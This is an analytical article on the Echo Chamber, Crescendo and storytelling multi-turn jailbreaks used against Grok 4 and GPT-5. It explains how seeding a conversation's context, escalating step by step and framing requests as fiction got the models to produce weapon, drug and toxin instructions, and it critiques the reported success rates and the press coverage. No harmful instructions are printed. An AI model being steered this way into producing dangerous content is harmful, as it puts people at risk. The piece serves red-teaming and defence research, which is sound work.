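# The Echo Chamber jailbreaks of Grok 4 and GPT-5

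## What Echo Chamber, Crescendo and the storytelling method are

Echo Chamber is a method of getting an AI chatbot to write things its developer trained or instructed it to refuse. Ahmad Alobaid, a researcher at the Barcelona security company NeuralTrust, published it on 23 June 2025. Within seven weeks, NeuralTrust had reported using it against two newly released flagship models, each time with a second method.

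One was Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI. xAI's launch page, *Grok 4* (2025), is dated 9 July 2025, and SecurityWeek's *Grok-4 Falls to a Jailbreak Two Days After Its Release* dates the successful attack to 11 July. The gap was probably a little under 48 hours, because Musk unveiled the model in a livestream late on the night of 9 July, according to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025). NeuralTrust attacked Grok 4 by combining Echo Chamber with Crescendo, a method that Microsoft researchers had published in April 2024. The other model was GPT-5, which OpenAI launched on 7 August, according to its *GPT‑5 and the new era of work* (2025). Jordà's *GPT-5 Jailbreak with Echo Chamber and Storytelling* (2025), which NeuralTrust published on 8 August, described an attack that kept the conversation inside a fictional story.

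### Jailbreaks and guardrails

A jailbreak is a way of wording input so that a model produces content its developer trained or instructed it to refuse. The attacker types into the same chat window as everybody else. A large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind these chatbots, learns from an enormous amount of text and usually picks up the dangerous parts along with the rest, so most safety work tries to keep the model from producing that material. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024), the paper that introduced Crescendo, describes a jailbreak as an attempt to narrow the gap between what a model can do and what it is willing to do.

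Guardrails are all the measures developers use to stop a model from producing forbidden output. The first is safety training, in which the developer trains the model on examples and feedback until it routinely refuses dangerous requests. The second is the system prompt, standing instructions that a developer places before the user's first message and that the user normally never sees. Many services also run filters, separate programs that check the model's input or output and can block either.

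These layers can fail separately. When Russinovich and colleagues tried Crescendo by hand on Google's Gemini Pro, the model produced forbidden text on all ten tasks, but on two, an output filter in the Gemini service was triggered afterwards. The team confirmed this by using the same model through its API, where the filter did not apply.

Guardrails hold up well against plain requests. In *The Echo Chamber Multi-Turn LLM Jailbreak*, NeuralTrust's research paper on the method, Alobaid, Jordà Roca and colleagues (2026) first put their forbidden requests directly to seven models from OpenAI and Google, and every model refused.

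Developers look for remaining weaknesses by red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to test it. They publish the results in a system card (sometimes called a model card), a report on a model's tests and safeguards that usually appears around its release. The standard measure in red-teaming is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model gave the forbidden content.

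That figure depends on how successes are counted and who judges them. Russinovich and colleagues ran an automated version of Crescendo ten times on each of fifty tasks against GPT-4. On average, 56.2% of the attempts succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded on 98% of the tasks, and either number could accurately be reported as the success rate. The judge is often another LLM. Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, found that their automated scorers sometimes departed from the team's own definition of a successful jailbreak, so they carried out their main examples by hand.

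### Why a conversation is harder to police than a message

Most older jailbreaks fitted into one message. The well-known "Do Anything Now" family used a single block of text to persuade the model to ignore its rules, while others added a computer-optimised string of characters. Russinovich and colleagues point out that such messages often contain recognisably malicious text, which defenders can filter once they know it.

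A multi-turn attack is a jailbreak spread over several messages in one conversation. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) describes how the harm can be scattered across messages that each look fairly innocent. A filter that checks each user message separately then finds nothing to block.

Before each new reply, though, the model reads the context, meaning the conversation so far, including its own replies. This lets a user type "make it shorter" and get a sensible result. It also means earlier text changes what the model writes next, by a surprising amount. Russinovich and colleagues measured the effect on LLaMA-2 70b, an openly available model from Meta. They chose a mild target, a paragraph containing a swear word, and led up to it with two harmless questions. They compared how likely the model was to begin its reply with "Sure" or with the "I" of "I cannot". The second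 question had a 36.2% chance of compliance when asked alone and a 99.99% chance when asked after the first. The final request succeeded 99.9% of the time after both questions and 17.3% of the time after only the second.

They also added the model's last reply to the context one sentence at a time, and the probability of compliance rose as they did. When they removed the most influential sentence, the probability still reached 100% by the end, so there was no single phrase that a filter could have looked for.

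In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks yet*, Li and colleagues (2024) had people attack defended models over several messages. Their success rate exceeded 70%, against defences that had reported single-digit rates for automated single-message attacks. Some of that gap may come from human ingenuity rather than the number of messages. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) offers a cleaner test, because it gave three models the same harmful aim either in one message or spread over a conversation with a simulated user. Models that had looked robust to the single message became much more compliant in the conversation.

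An output filter is better placed than an input filter, because the forbidden content must eventually appear in a reply. Russinovich and Salem (2025) wrote in *Crescendo* that output filters were the only defence they knew of against multi-turn jailbreaks. These filters often fail, though. One blocked two of the Gemini tasks but not the other eight.

Developers also had a practical reason to test conversations less than single messages. A single-message test can use a fixed list of prompts that anyone can rerun on any model. In a multi-turn attack, each message depends on the model's last reply, so there is no fixed list to reuse. Russinovich and colleagues complained in 2024 that all existing benchmarks covered only single-turn jailbreaks.

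### Does the model really trust its own words?

The usual explanation for why these methods work is that a model tends to stay consistent with what it has already written, though the best evidence on the mechanism supports only part of it. Russinovich and colleagues compare Crescendo to the "foot-in-the-door" effect in psychology, where people who have agreed to a small request are more likely to agree to a large one. Alobaid and colleagues call the model's tendency a "consistency bias".

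Bullwinkel and colleagues, a Microsoft team that includes two of Crescendo's three inventors, studied the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model, and a version of it that other researchers had hardened against jailbreaks. First they trained a classifier to tell from those numbers whether the model was processing a harmful or a harmless exchange, and it was right more than 99% of the time on single-message examples. Then they took the final, forbidden reply from each of five successful Crescendo conversations and had the model read the same reply with different amounts of the earlier conversation.

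As they included more of the conversation, the classifier tended to label less of the same reply harmful. In four of the five cases, the sharpest drop came when they restored just one earlier exchange. This fits with how poorly the hardening carried over to conversations. It had cut the average success rate of single-message attacks to 3.8%, but automated Crescendo still succeeded 54.2% of the time against the hardened model, compared with 64.2% against the original.

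Next the team pasted the whole conversation into one user message, so that nothing marked the earlier replies as the model's own. The classifier's results barely changed. Hiding the earlier replies altogether had a large effect in some conversations and a small one in others. What text is in the context seems to matter a good deal, and who wrote it very little. This evidence suggests that a conversation is useful to the attacker mainly because the model writes that text for them.

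Five conversations with one family of small models don't settle the question, and Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that the classifier may have picked up some difference other than harmfulness. They also studied only Crescendo. Nobody in this line of work has run the same experiment on Echo Chamber, so its "consistency bias" remains a plausible hypothesis.

### What each method exploits

Crescendo, which Russinovich and colleagues described in a paper first posted on 2 April 2024, leads a conversation toward a forbidden topic in small steps. The attacker starts with an innocuous, related topic, and each later request refers to what the model has just written. Every message is in ordinary, readable English. The model complies because each request goes only slightly further than the one it has already answered.

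Alobaid told SecurityWeek (*New AI Jailbreak Bypasses Guardrails With Ease*) that he "stumbled" on Echo Chamber while running routine tests on LLMs, and at first thought something was wrong. The attack exploits a model's readiness to fill in what a text leaves open. In *Echo Chamber*, Alobaid (2025) explains the name as a feedback loop. Hints planted early shape the model's replies, and later prompts build on those replies, which strengthens the harmful undertone each time. The model is the first to write the harmful content explicitly. SC Media's headline describes this as a method that "tricks LLMs into poisoning their own context" (*AI jailbreak method tricks LLMs into poisoning their own context*).

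SecurityWeek fairly contrasts Echo Chamber with Crescendo by saying that Echo Chamber never tells the model where to go, but the two methods are more alike than you might expect from their separate names. Both depend on the model's earlier replies, both work through ordinary chat access with no knowledge of the model's internals, and Alobaid and colleagues themselves class Echo Chamber as a method of gradual escalation. They differ in how much the user's messages reveal. Someone who read only those messages could often guess the topic of a Crescendo attack, but would have a harder time with Echo Chamber.

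The storytelling method disguises a request for forbidden information as a request for more of a story's plot, so the attacker never has to state the aim. Jordà calls the story a "camouflage layer" and argues that staying consistent with the fictional world draws the model towards the target. The idea wasn't new in August 2025, since Alobaid had noted in June that prompts resembling stories or hypothetical discussions worked particularly well. Storytelling is therefore perhaps better understood as one setting for Echo Chamber that NeuralTrust later named as a separate technique.

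### Why they combine

All three methods manipulate the conversation's context. The text one method leaves there is available to the next, so an attacker can switch methods without starting over.

Crescendo helps when Echo Chamber gets stuck. Alobaid and colleagues report that the conversation sometimes loops or drifts away from the target when it is already close, and that Crescendo or a similar method can often complete the jailbreak. According to TechTalks' *Jailbreaking Grok-4* (2025), this often took just two more exchanges. For GPT-5, storytelling replaced Crescendo, as Infosecurity Magazine's *GPT-5 Safeguards Bypassed Using Storytelling-Driven Jailbreak* noted. Its role was a little different, since the story ran through the conversation and gave the model a reason to keep elaborating.

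TechTalks describes the combination as more effective than either method alone. That may well be true, but NeuralTrust's research paper doesn't establish it, because Alobaid and colleagues excluded combined attacks and measured only Echo Chamber.

### NeuralTrust's interest in the result

NeuralTrust, founded in 2024, sells protection against the kind of attack it reports. Three days after Alobaid's post, NeuralTrust (2025) announced that it had already built Echo Chamber into TrustGate, a gateway that filters traffic between a company's software and the AI models it uses, and TrustTest, a red-teaming tool. In the same announcement, NeuralTrust called the attack a "wake-up call for the industry" and boasted of press coverage reaching 21 million readers a month.

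The launch reports follow the same pattern. Jordà's post on GPT-5 ends by recommending red-teaming and an AI gateway. The Grok 4 report, *Grok-4 Jailbreak* (Pignati, 2025), remains on the company's site in a version updated in October 2026. That version says TrustGate can detect such attacks and invites readers to try it free.

By June 2026 NeuralTrust had raised $20 million. The Next Web's *NeuralTrust raised $20M to police the AI agents companies can’t even count* described its business as a control layer for AI agents, which are programs that act on their own and that large firms now run. In its statement on the funding, NeuralTrust (2026) cited Echo Chamber as evidence that its research defines the field.

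A company can profit from a true finding, and companies often fund security research by selling security products. Microsoft, where Crescendo was developed, also sells content filters. But Crescendo was peer reviewed for USENIX Security, a leading academic conference. Echo Chamber's research paper has a co-author from outside the company and comes with public code, so others can check the work. The reports on Grok 4 and GPT-5 were posts on the company's blog, published within two days of each launch, when a striking result would get the most attention.

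## What NeuralTrust reported about Grok 4 and GPT-5, and how the press retold it

NeuralTrust's report on Grok 4 gives three success rates but not the number of attempts. Its report on GPT-5 describes one successful attack and gives no success rate. The reports are good evidence that the attacks could work, but poor evidence of how often they did.

### The Grok 4 test

Alobaid announced the Grok 4 result in a blog post on 11 July 2025. NeuralTrust has since rewritten that post, so the press coverage that quoted it is the best guide to its original text.

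The researchers first tried to get instructions for making a Molotov cocktail. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Grok-4 Jailbroken Two Days After Release Using Combined Attack*, their opening prompts were too direct and triggered Grok 4's safeguards. Subtler prompts let them start the Echo Chamber attack, but "it wasn't sufficient on its own", according to the post that SecurityWeek quoted. The researchers then switched to Crescendo and got the instructions two exchanges later.

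The researchers then tested more objectives by hand. The three with published results make up the whole "illegal activities" category in the Crescendo paper's list of fifteen tasks. The combined attack succeeded in 67% of attempts for the Molotov cocktail, 50% for methamphetamine and 30% for a toxin. In one attempt, the model produced the harmful answer before the researchers had used Crescendo.

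The toxin task, which came from Russinovich and colleagues, asked for a homemade recipe for botulinum toxin, an extremely potent poison that bacteria produce. They counted it among their harder tasks when they tested Crescendo against added defences, which fits with it having the lowest of the three success rates. There was some confusion about the toxin in the press. SecurityWeek described it as toxic substances or chemical weapons, and Infosecurity Magazine also wrote of chemical weapons.

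### The GPT-5 test

Jordà makes a smaller claim in the report on GPT-5. The team manually tested gpt-5-chat, one of several models OpenAI released under the GPT-5 name, and tried only one objective, again the Molotov cocktail, "to validate feasibility". The results table has one row, which reads "Successful instance observed", and Jordà describes the results as qualitative.

The post doesn't say how many conversations failed. Some probably did, because Jordà remarks that certain kinds of story made more progress than others, which would be hard to notice from one conversation.

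SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI’s new safety-training method* said the attack took three user inputs. Jordà's published excerpt contains three user messages, but Jordà presents it as a short, sanitized selection of the key turns, so the real conversation may have been longer.

### How much the percentages can tell us

A success rate means little without the number of attempts. Neither the current version of the Grok 4 page nor the July coverage in SecurityWeek, Infosecurity Magazine and TechTalks gives that number. The coverage says only that the attack succeeded in "a significant number of attempts".

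The smallest counts that would produce the three figures are two successes in three attempts, one in two, and three in ten. Counts this small would establish little, as their 95% confidence intervals show. Such an interval is roughly the range of underlying success rates reasonably compatible with the observed result.

Two successes in three attempts are compatible with an underlying success rate *p* anywhere from about 9% to 99%. These are the ends of the exact 95% confidence interval. At the lower end, two or more successes would happen only 2.5% of the time, so 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ = 0.025 and *p* is about 0.09. At the upper end, two or fewer successes would happen only 2.5% of the time, so 1 − *p*³ = 0.025 and *p* is about 0.99.

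| Objective | Reported rate | Smallest count that fits | Exact 95% interval | Count with 30 attempts | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molotov cocktail | 67% | 2 of 3 | 9–99% | 20 of 30 | 47–83% |
| Methamphetamine | 50% | 1 of 2 | 1–99% | 15 of 30 | 31–69% |
| Toxin | 30% | 3 of 10 | 7–65% | 9 of 30 | 15–49% |

If NeuralTrust tried each objective equally often, it would have needed at least 30 attempts at each to get all three figures. That would be a decent manual test, and enough to conclude that Grok 4 produced the Molotov instructions more readily than the toxin recipe. Even that conclusion would be unsafe with the smallest counts.

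For GPT-5, one success in one attempt would have an interval from 2.5% to 100%. Any unreported failures would pull both ends down.

These calculations also assume that every attempt had the same chance of success, which is doubtful for manual testing because people learn as they go. The team learned to be subtler from Grok 4's first refusals. It is unclear from the published accounts whether those early failures count towards the 67%, or whether rewording a refused message counted as a new attempt. In NeuralTrust's later manual tests, Alobaid and colleagues usually edited and resubmitted a message when the model rejected it, and allowed themselves up to four attempts per task.

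None of this makes the results false, since one success is enough to show that a jailbreak is possible. In those later tests, Echo Chamber alone got Grok 4 to give the Molotov instructions, which supports the July finding that Grok 4 was vulnerable but makes Crescendo's contribution harder to judge.

NeuralTrust would have needed to run each method alone on the same objectives to measure that contribution, and neither launch report includes such a comparison. Alobaid told TechTalks that individual attacks often rely on patterns that models have already learned to guard against, so combining them is "like taking a side road to bypass a heavily guarded main gate". That hypothesis is reasonable, but Crescendo alone had already produced the Molotov manual on all seven models that Russinovich and colleagues attacked by hand, and it might have done the same on Grok 4.

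The accounts of the Grok 4 and GPT-5 tests also mention no grader outside NeuralTrust and don't address whether the instructions were correct. Correctness matters most for the toxin, since a model can easily write a convincing recipe that wouldn't work. By comparison, Russinovich and colleagues had GPT-4 judge the answers in their automated runs, then used it again to review those verdicts. They also scored answers with two commercial moderation services and inspected the best ones themselves.

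### Would a keyword filter have caught it?

NeuralTrust concluded from both tests that filters looking for keywords or harmful intent are insufficient. The published GPT-5 conversation is a poor example of keyword filters failing, because the user names the weapon in the first message and a crude filter for that word would have blocked it. SecurityWeek had described the key to Echo Chamber as never directly introducing a dangerous word, which doesn't fit this excerpt.

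Such a filter would be a bad idea for most products, because it would also block a student asking about the Winter War or a novelist writing about a riot, and an attacker it blocked could try a different word. So NeuralTrust may well be right about keyword filters, but it didn't test one. Infosecurity Magazine nevertheless reported the prediction as a finding, writing that keyword-based filtering "was ineffective" against the GPT-5 attack.

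The conclusion about intent has better support. Individually, the messages in the excerpt look like requests about a story, although the weapon's name might make a careful reader suspicious. GPT-5 kept responding even though the name was in the conversation. The excerpt is therefore better evidence that the model misjudged what the user wanted than that the attacker hid the dangerous words.

### The Grok 4 page, rewritten

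The Grok 4 report now online is the October 2026 version, although the page still carries the date 11 July 2025. The byline is now Pignati's, whereas CSO Online's *New Grok-4 AI breached within 48 hours using ‘whispered’ jailbreaks* attributed the July post to Alobaid. The three success rates haven't changed.

Some of the additions would be useful if accurate. Pignati writes that the researchers used the live Grok 4 API between 9 and 11 July, without a system prompt, and started each test in a new session. They counted a success only when the model produced step-by-step harmful output that matched the objective. The missing system prompt matters because a finished product would normally have one as a guardrail. But these details appeared fifteen months after the test, and none of the July coverage in SecurityWeek, Infosecurity Magazine, CSO Online or TechTalks mentions them.

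The July text that SecurityWeek quoted said the switch to Crescendo "typically succeeds within two iterations", after which the model either refuses or gives in. Pignati's later version is stronger, saying that the switch succeeded within two turns "in every case" where Echo Chamber had established a foothold. Since 70% of the toxin attempts failed, that can only be true if all those failures happened before there was a foothold. It would be trivially true if "foothold" just means whatever came before a success.

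The new page also contains statistics with doubtful labels. It states that multi-turn attacks succeed in 92.78% of "enterprise test environments" and credits NeuralTrust's own data from 2026. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025), a study by the technology company Cisco of eight models that anyone can download, contains the same figure. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the figure in that study was the success rate of multi-turn attacks on one model, Mistral Large-2. The page's figure is much more likely to be a mislabelled copy than an unrelated measurement that happens to agree to two decimal places. Pignati also credits a figure of 73% to NeuralTrust's data near the top of the page and to a survey by the research firm Gartner further down.

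Pignati reports that Crescendo had "a 10 out of 10 success rate" against four models. In the Crescendo paper, the ten were different tasks, with up to four attempts at each, so the figure can't be compared with the percentages for Grok 4.

Other additions were plainly made after the test. The page cites *Grok 4 Without Guardrails* (2025), a Grok 4 evaluation by another security company, SplxAI, which came out on 14 July, three days after the date at the top of Pignati's page. The page also has a table of recommended controls for five kinds of deployment, and every row includes a NeuralTrust product.

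### How the press retold it

Most outlets reported the basic facts correctly, including the three percentages. The worst mistake was in CSO Online, which said Echo Chamber exploits a model's trust in consistency "across conversations", with the attacker opening a new thread that refers to earlier chats. Echo Chamber works inside one conversation. A company that believed CSO Online might have stopped its chatbot from remembering earlier chats as a defense, which would have done nothing against this attack.

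Ahmed made the same mistake in *Researchers Jailbreak Elon Musk’s Grok-4 AI Within 48 Hours of Launch*, an article for the security site Hackread that also referred to "multiple conversations". It shares the word "whispered" and two examples of earlier jailbreaks with CSO Online's article, so one article probably drew on the other. SC Media's *New Grok-4 AI immediately jailbroken* then summarised Hackread's article and repeated the error. In August, CSO Online's *GPT-5 jailbroken hours after launch using ‘Echo Chamber’ and Storytelling exploit* gave the same explanation again, a few paragraphs after correctly describing the GPT-5 attack as a single conversation.

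Ahmed also wrote that Grok 4 gave instructions for Molotov cocktails "67% of the time". A casual reader could think this is how often Grok 4 does so for ordinary users, but it was the success rate of specialists using a jailbreak method they had designed.

Press coverage of the GPT-5 jailbreak implied more testing than NeuralTrust had reported. SecurityWeek's *Red Teams Jailbreak GPT-5 With Ease, Warn It’s ‘Nearly Unusable’ for Enterprise* quoted NeuralTrust as having succeeded "in controlled trials against gpt-5-chat". That phrase isn't in the published post and may have come from a statement to journalists or an earlier draft. It suggests a planned series of tests and a baseline for comparison, and Jordà reports neither. Techzine's *GPT-5 jailbroken within 24 hours* passed on a report from the security outlet Dark Reading that the attack would also work on Grok 4 and Google's Gemini. But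 NeuralTrust had broken Grok 4 with Crescendo, and its launch reports contain no test of storytelling on either model.

The outside experts in these articles mostly worked for other security companies. SiliconANGLE's *Researchers jailbreak GPT-5 with multi-turn Echo Chamber storytelling* (2025) quoted executives from SlashNext and Acuvity, and CSO Online quoted people from Bugcrowd and Noma Security. None of them said they had rerun NeuralTrust's attack. Trey Ford of Bugcrowd acknowledged a business motive, telling CSO Online that security vendors test each major release partly for the sake of "verifying their value proposition". SC Media reported that two other companies, Tenable and SPLX (the new name of SplxAI), had jailbroken GPT-5 with their own methods, which makes NeuralTrust's success less surprising.

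### Two tests recorded as harm

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that advises mostly wealthy countries on policy, runs a public monitor of AI incidents and hazards, which lists both jailbreaks as incidents. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an incident as an event in which an AI system leads to actual harm, such as injury or damage to property, and a hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to such harm.

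The OECD's entry on Grok 4, *Grok-4 AI Jailbroken Within 48 Hours Using Combined Attack Methods* (2025), describes the test as "realized harm". Its entry on GPT-5, *Researchers Bypass GPT-5 Safety with Echo Chamber Jailbreak* (2025), is more accurate because it acknowledges that harm to people or property depends on someone acting on the instructions. But it still classes the event as an incident because it says that producing the text already harmed communities. "Hazard" would have been the better label, since the people who received the text were researchers who had set out to get it, and NeuralTrust redacted the instructions before publishing.

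The mistake probably comes from how the monitor labels events. Language models classify news stories as incidents or hazards, and each event takes the label that most of its articles receive. The Grok 4 entry lists five articles, each followed by an argument for calling the event an incident. All five retell the same NeuralTrust report, so their agreement adds no evidence. The OECD marks the entries' text as AI-generated and warns that it doesn't verify the information. Someone counting incidents in the database could easily miss these notices and count the two tests as two harms.

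### What xAI and OpenAI said

Neither xAI nor OpenAI confirmed or disputed the results in any of this coverage. xAI did not immediately respond to CSO Online's questions about Grok 4, nor did OpenAI to its questions about GPT-5. An OpenAI spokesperson told SC Media in a general statement that the company takes steps to reduce malicious use and is "continually improving safeguards" against exploits such as jailbreaks. The spokesperson did not mention NeuralTrust's attack or any change that OpenAI had made because of it.

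It isn't clear that either xAI or OpenAI heard about the attack before the public did. Alobaid and colleagues say they notified the affected providers before releasing their paper, but Jordà's post and the current Grok 4 page don't mention any notice. Russinovich and colleagues reported Crescendo to OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and Microsoft, their employer, and gave them three months to make fixes before publishing. NeuralTrust published its GPT-5 report the day after the launch, which left OpenAI almost no time to fix anything first.

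## Controlled tests of Echo Chamber

NeuralTrust ran two larger tests of Echo Chamber, one before the launch reports and one after. In the first, which Alobaid published with the method in June 2025, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time in half of the content categories. In the second, reported in a January 2026 research paper, it succeeded in 45.0% of runs, compared with 28.6% for Crescendo. The second test is far better documented and shows that Echo Chamber works on many models, but its lead over Crescendo is uncertain, and it has no lead on the two GPT-5 models tested.

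### The June 2025 evaluation

Alobaid reported 200 jailbreak attempts per model across eight categories of forbidden content, adapted from the Crescendo paper. The success rate was above 90% for sexism, violence, hate speech and pornography, about 80% for misinformation and self-harm, and above 40% for profanity and illegal activity. The launch tests on Grok 4 and GPT-5 used illegal-activity tasks, one of the two categories in which Echo Chamber had succeeded least often.

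The description of the test is inconsistent. Alobaid names five models in the summary, three from OpenAI and two from Google, but refers to "two leading LLMs" in the section on methods. Ten attempts with each of two versions of the attack in eight categories makes 160 attempts per model, not the stated 200. Ten categories would make 200, so the write-up may have left out two. NeuralTrust's press release three days later introduced another discrepancy by listing "illegal instructions" among the categories with success rates above 90%.

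Alobaid counted an attempt as successful if the model produced harmful or restricted content without a refusal or warning, but doesn't say who or what judged this. Alobaid also didn't compare Echo Chamber with another attack. Most successes took one to three turns, and any that took only one were really single-message jailbreaks.

### The January 2026 paper

Alobaid and colleagues automated Echo Chamber and ran it against seven models on twelve tasks, three each in violence, hacking, fraud and misinformation. They ran Crescendo and an old "Do Anything Now" message on the same tasks.

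The results were published as percentages without counts, but the counts can be worked out. Three tasks on seven models make 21 runs per category and 84 per method. The percentages for Crescendo and "Do Anything Now" fit those totals, but Echo Chamber's don't. Its 55.0% on violence matches 11 successes out of 20, but no whole number of successes out of 21.

| Category | Echo Chamber | Crescendo | "Do Anything Now" |
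|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 11 of 20 (55.0%) | 4 of 21 (19.0%) | 0 of 21 (0.0%) |
| Hacking | 10 of 20 (50.0%) | 6 of 21 (28.6%) | 2 of 21 (9.5%) |
| Fraud | 10 of 20 (50.0%) | 14 of 21 (66.7%) | 3 of 21 (14.3%) |
| Misinformation | 5 of 20 (25.0%) | 0 of 21 (0.0%) | 3 of 21 (14.3%) |
| All | 36 of 80 (45.0%) | 24 of 84 (28.6%) | 8 of 84 (9.5%) |

Four Echo Chamber runs therefore seem to be missing. Alobaid and colleagues don't mention missing runs, but their separate breakdowns by task and by model give the same totals. One possible cause is Gemini 2.5 Pro, the Google model that wrote the attacks, which they say sometimes refused to write or evaluate them. Echo Chamber's success rate would be 42.9% if all four missing runs were failures and 47.6% if all were successes.

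### How firm is the lead over Crescendo?

The small number of tasks is a bigger limitation than the missing runs. A task that suits one method tends to suit it on several models, so seven runs of the same task provide less evidence than runs of seven different tasks. On one weapon-design task, Echo Chamber succeeded on all seven models and Crescendo on only one, which accounts for six of Echo Chamber's twelve additional successes over Crescendo.

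Two of the fraud tasks are requests for instruction in identity theft, worded almost identically. Echo Chamber did better on one (4 of 6 against 2 of 7), and Crescendo did better on the other (6 of 7 against 3 of 7). If such a small change of wording can reverse the result, a different set of twelve tasks might have produced a quite different lead.

If all the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for Echo Chamber's lead over Crescendo would be about 2 to 31 percentage points. A rough task-by-task comparison, counting the missing runs as failures, gives a wider interval. Echo Chamber's average lead is one success per seven models, or 14.3 points. The standard deviation of the twelve differences is 2.45 successes, so the standard error is 2.45/√12, or 0.71, and the interval is 1 ± 2.2 × 0.71 successes, which runs from 8 points behind Crescendo to 37 points ahead. Echo Chamber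 is probably the stronger method on tasks like these, but the test doesn't establish it.

Echo Chamber's lead over Crescendo also comes entirely from the five older models, where Echo Chamber succeeded in 32 of 57 runs and Crescendo in 19 of 60. On the smaller GPT-5 models, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano, Echo Chamber succeeded in 4 of 23 runs and Crescendo in 5 of 24.

Gemini 2.5 Pro ran the attacks, judged whether they had worked, and was also one of the seven targets. The team added a second automated check against written descriptions of success and failure, but manually reviewed only the highest-performing prompts.

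Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that using the same judge for both methods doesn't make the comparison fair if the judge makes different mistakes on each. Suppose two attacks both truly succeed 30% of the time, and the judge recognises 90% of the real successes. If it also counts 5% of one attack's failures and 20% of the other's as successes, the measured rates will be 30.5% and 41% on average. Alobaid and colleagues don't report their judge's error rates, so some of the lead could have arisen this way.

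### What the paper leaves untested

The paper does not properly test either launch result. Combined attacks were outside its scope, and its automated test did not include Grok 4, the full-size GPT-5, or the gpt-5-chat model that NeuralTrust had attacked in August.

Grok 4 appears only in a small manual test, in which the researchers tried Echo Chamber on five models with three tasks: a racist manifesto, an article claiming that all vaccines are unsafe, and the Molotov cocktail instructions. The attack succeeded on all three tasks with Grok 4 and in 14 of 15 cases overall, failing only with GPT-4.1 on the Molotov cocktail task.

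However, each task allowed up to four attempts, so even a fairly unreliable method could produce a row of successes. An attack that works 30% of the time has a 76% chance of succeeding at least once in four independent attempts.

### Is it the conversation or the number of tries?

The same arithmetic supports a broader objection to multi-turn attacks, which is that some may succeed simply because they amount to asking repeatedly. Yang and colleagues argued this in 2025, as Alobaid and colleagues acknowledge. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so a model that refuses a request once may answer it later. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 1% chance per try, which grows to about 60% over 90 tries.

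Simply repeating a harmful request can work well on older models. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small Meta model from 2023, without any jailbreak. It complied with none of them on a single try. When they sent each request 100 times, an LLM judge found at least one harmful answer for 50% of the requests, while an informal manual check found one for about 42%.

Chouldechova and colleagues reached an 83% success rate on the same model by sending each of 160 requests 50 times. An earlier study had reported 88% on that model for the best of 17 jailbreak methods. The two studies used different judges, and many of the 160 requests were fairly innocent questions about things like dating apps, so the 83% probably overstates the danger. Still, the result weakens the case for sophisticated jailbreaks.

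All seven models in the January paper refused the direct requests, but Alobaid and colleagues don't report resending each request as many times as Echo Chamber sent messages. If resending had worked equally well, the weakness would be that refusals are random, and a conversation would just be one way of getting more tries. A developer could then reduce the problem considerably by limiting how often a user can retry a refused request.

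There is decent evidence that conversation matters as well, at least for some models. *Automating Deception* (Kumarappan and Mujoo, 2025) tested models on the same final request with and without the conversation that led up to it, so extra tries at that request can't explain any difference in compliance. Across 1,000 scenarios about illegal activities, the earlier conversation raised GPT-4o mini's compliance from 0.7% to 33.5% and GPT-5's from 28.9% to 43.9%. It made almost no difference to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which complied about 1% of the time or less either way. With offensive content, the conversation sometimes lowered compliance. GPT-5 mini's fell from 78.8% to 68.2%.

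*MultiBreak* (2026) also found that multi-turn attacks succeeded more often than single-message attacks with the same aims when each had one try, and that longer conversations did better. But a separate program wrote the single-message attacks, so differences in prompt quality may explain part of the gap.

The objection fits some multi-turn attacks much better than others. In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested five of them, first with up to 50 exchanges and then with at most ten, no restarts and three retries per turn. On the full GPT-5, Chain of Attack's success rate fell from 81.1% to 45.9%, while Crescendo's hardly changed, at 24.1% and 24.8%. Echo Chamber wasn't among the five, so the results don't show which of the two it resembles.

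### Can one message do the same work?

If an attacker can get the same result from a single message, the back-and-forth isn't essential either. Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *One-Shot is Enough*, took 537 successful jailbreak conversations that people wrote for Li and colleagues' study and condensed the user's side of each into one message. On GPT-4o, the original conversations succeeded 71.5% of the time and the condensed messages 89.0%.

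That gain of 17.5 points overstates the single message's advantage. Ha and colleagues condensed each conversation in three ways and counted the best result, which gave the single message three chances to the conversation's one. Individually, the three versions scored 68.2%, 81.4% and 85.8% on GPT-4o. On Llama-3-70b, all three did worse than the original conversations. Across the four chatbots tested, the single message did better in six of the twelve comparisons, once by only 0.1 points. Some tactics, such as building on a model's refusal, seemed to need more than one message.

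Even so, a condensed message often did about as well as the full conversation, which is a problem for the usual explanation of Echo Chamber, that the model "trusts" its own words. Bullwinkel and colleagues had found that it mattered little whether earlier replies were marked as the model's own, and Ha and colleagues left those replies out altogether. No one has published a test of whether Echo Chamber conversations can be condensed in the same way, but if they can, this "trust" would explain little of their success.

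A conversation may mainly help attackers discover what to ask. Ha and colleagues started from conversations that had already succeeded, which professional red-teamers had worked hard to find. *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* (Wei, Lee and Erichson, 2026) similarly found that about half of an attacker's messages were enough, on average, to make the same progress again, though the attacker may have needed the others to find them. If so, limiting the length of conversations would slow attackers down but not remove the weakness, because they could reuse what they had learned.

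### Comparing success rates across studies

NeuralTrust reported success rates of over 90% in June 2025; 67%, 50% and 30% for Grok 4 in July; and 45.0% in January 2026. Comparing these rates can't show whether the attack was getting weaker or the models safer, because the tasks, models and ways of running the attack all changed.

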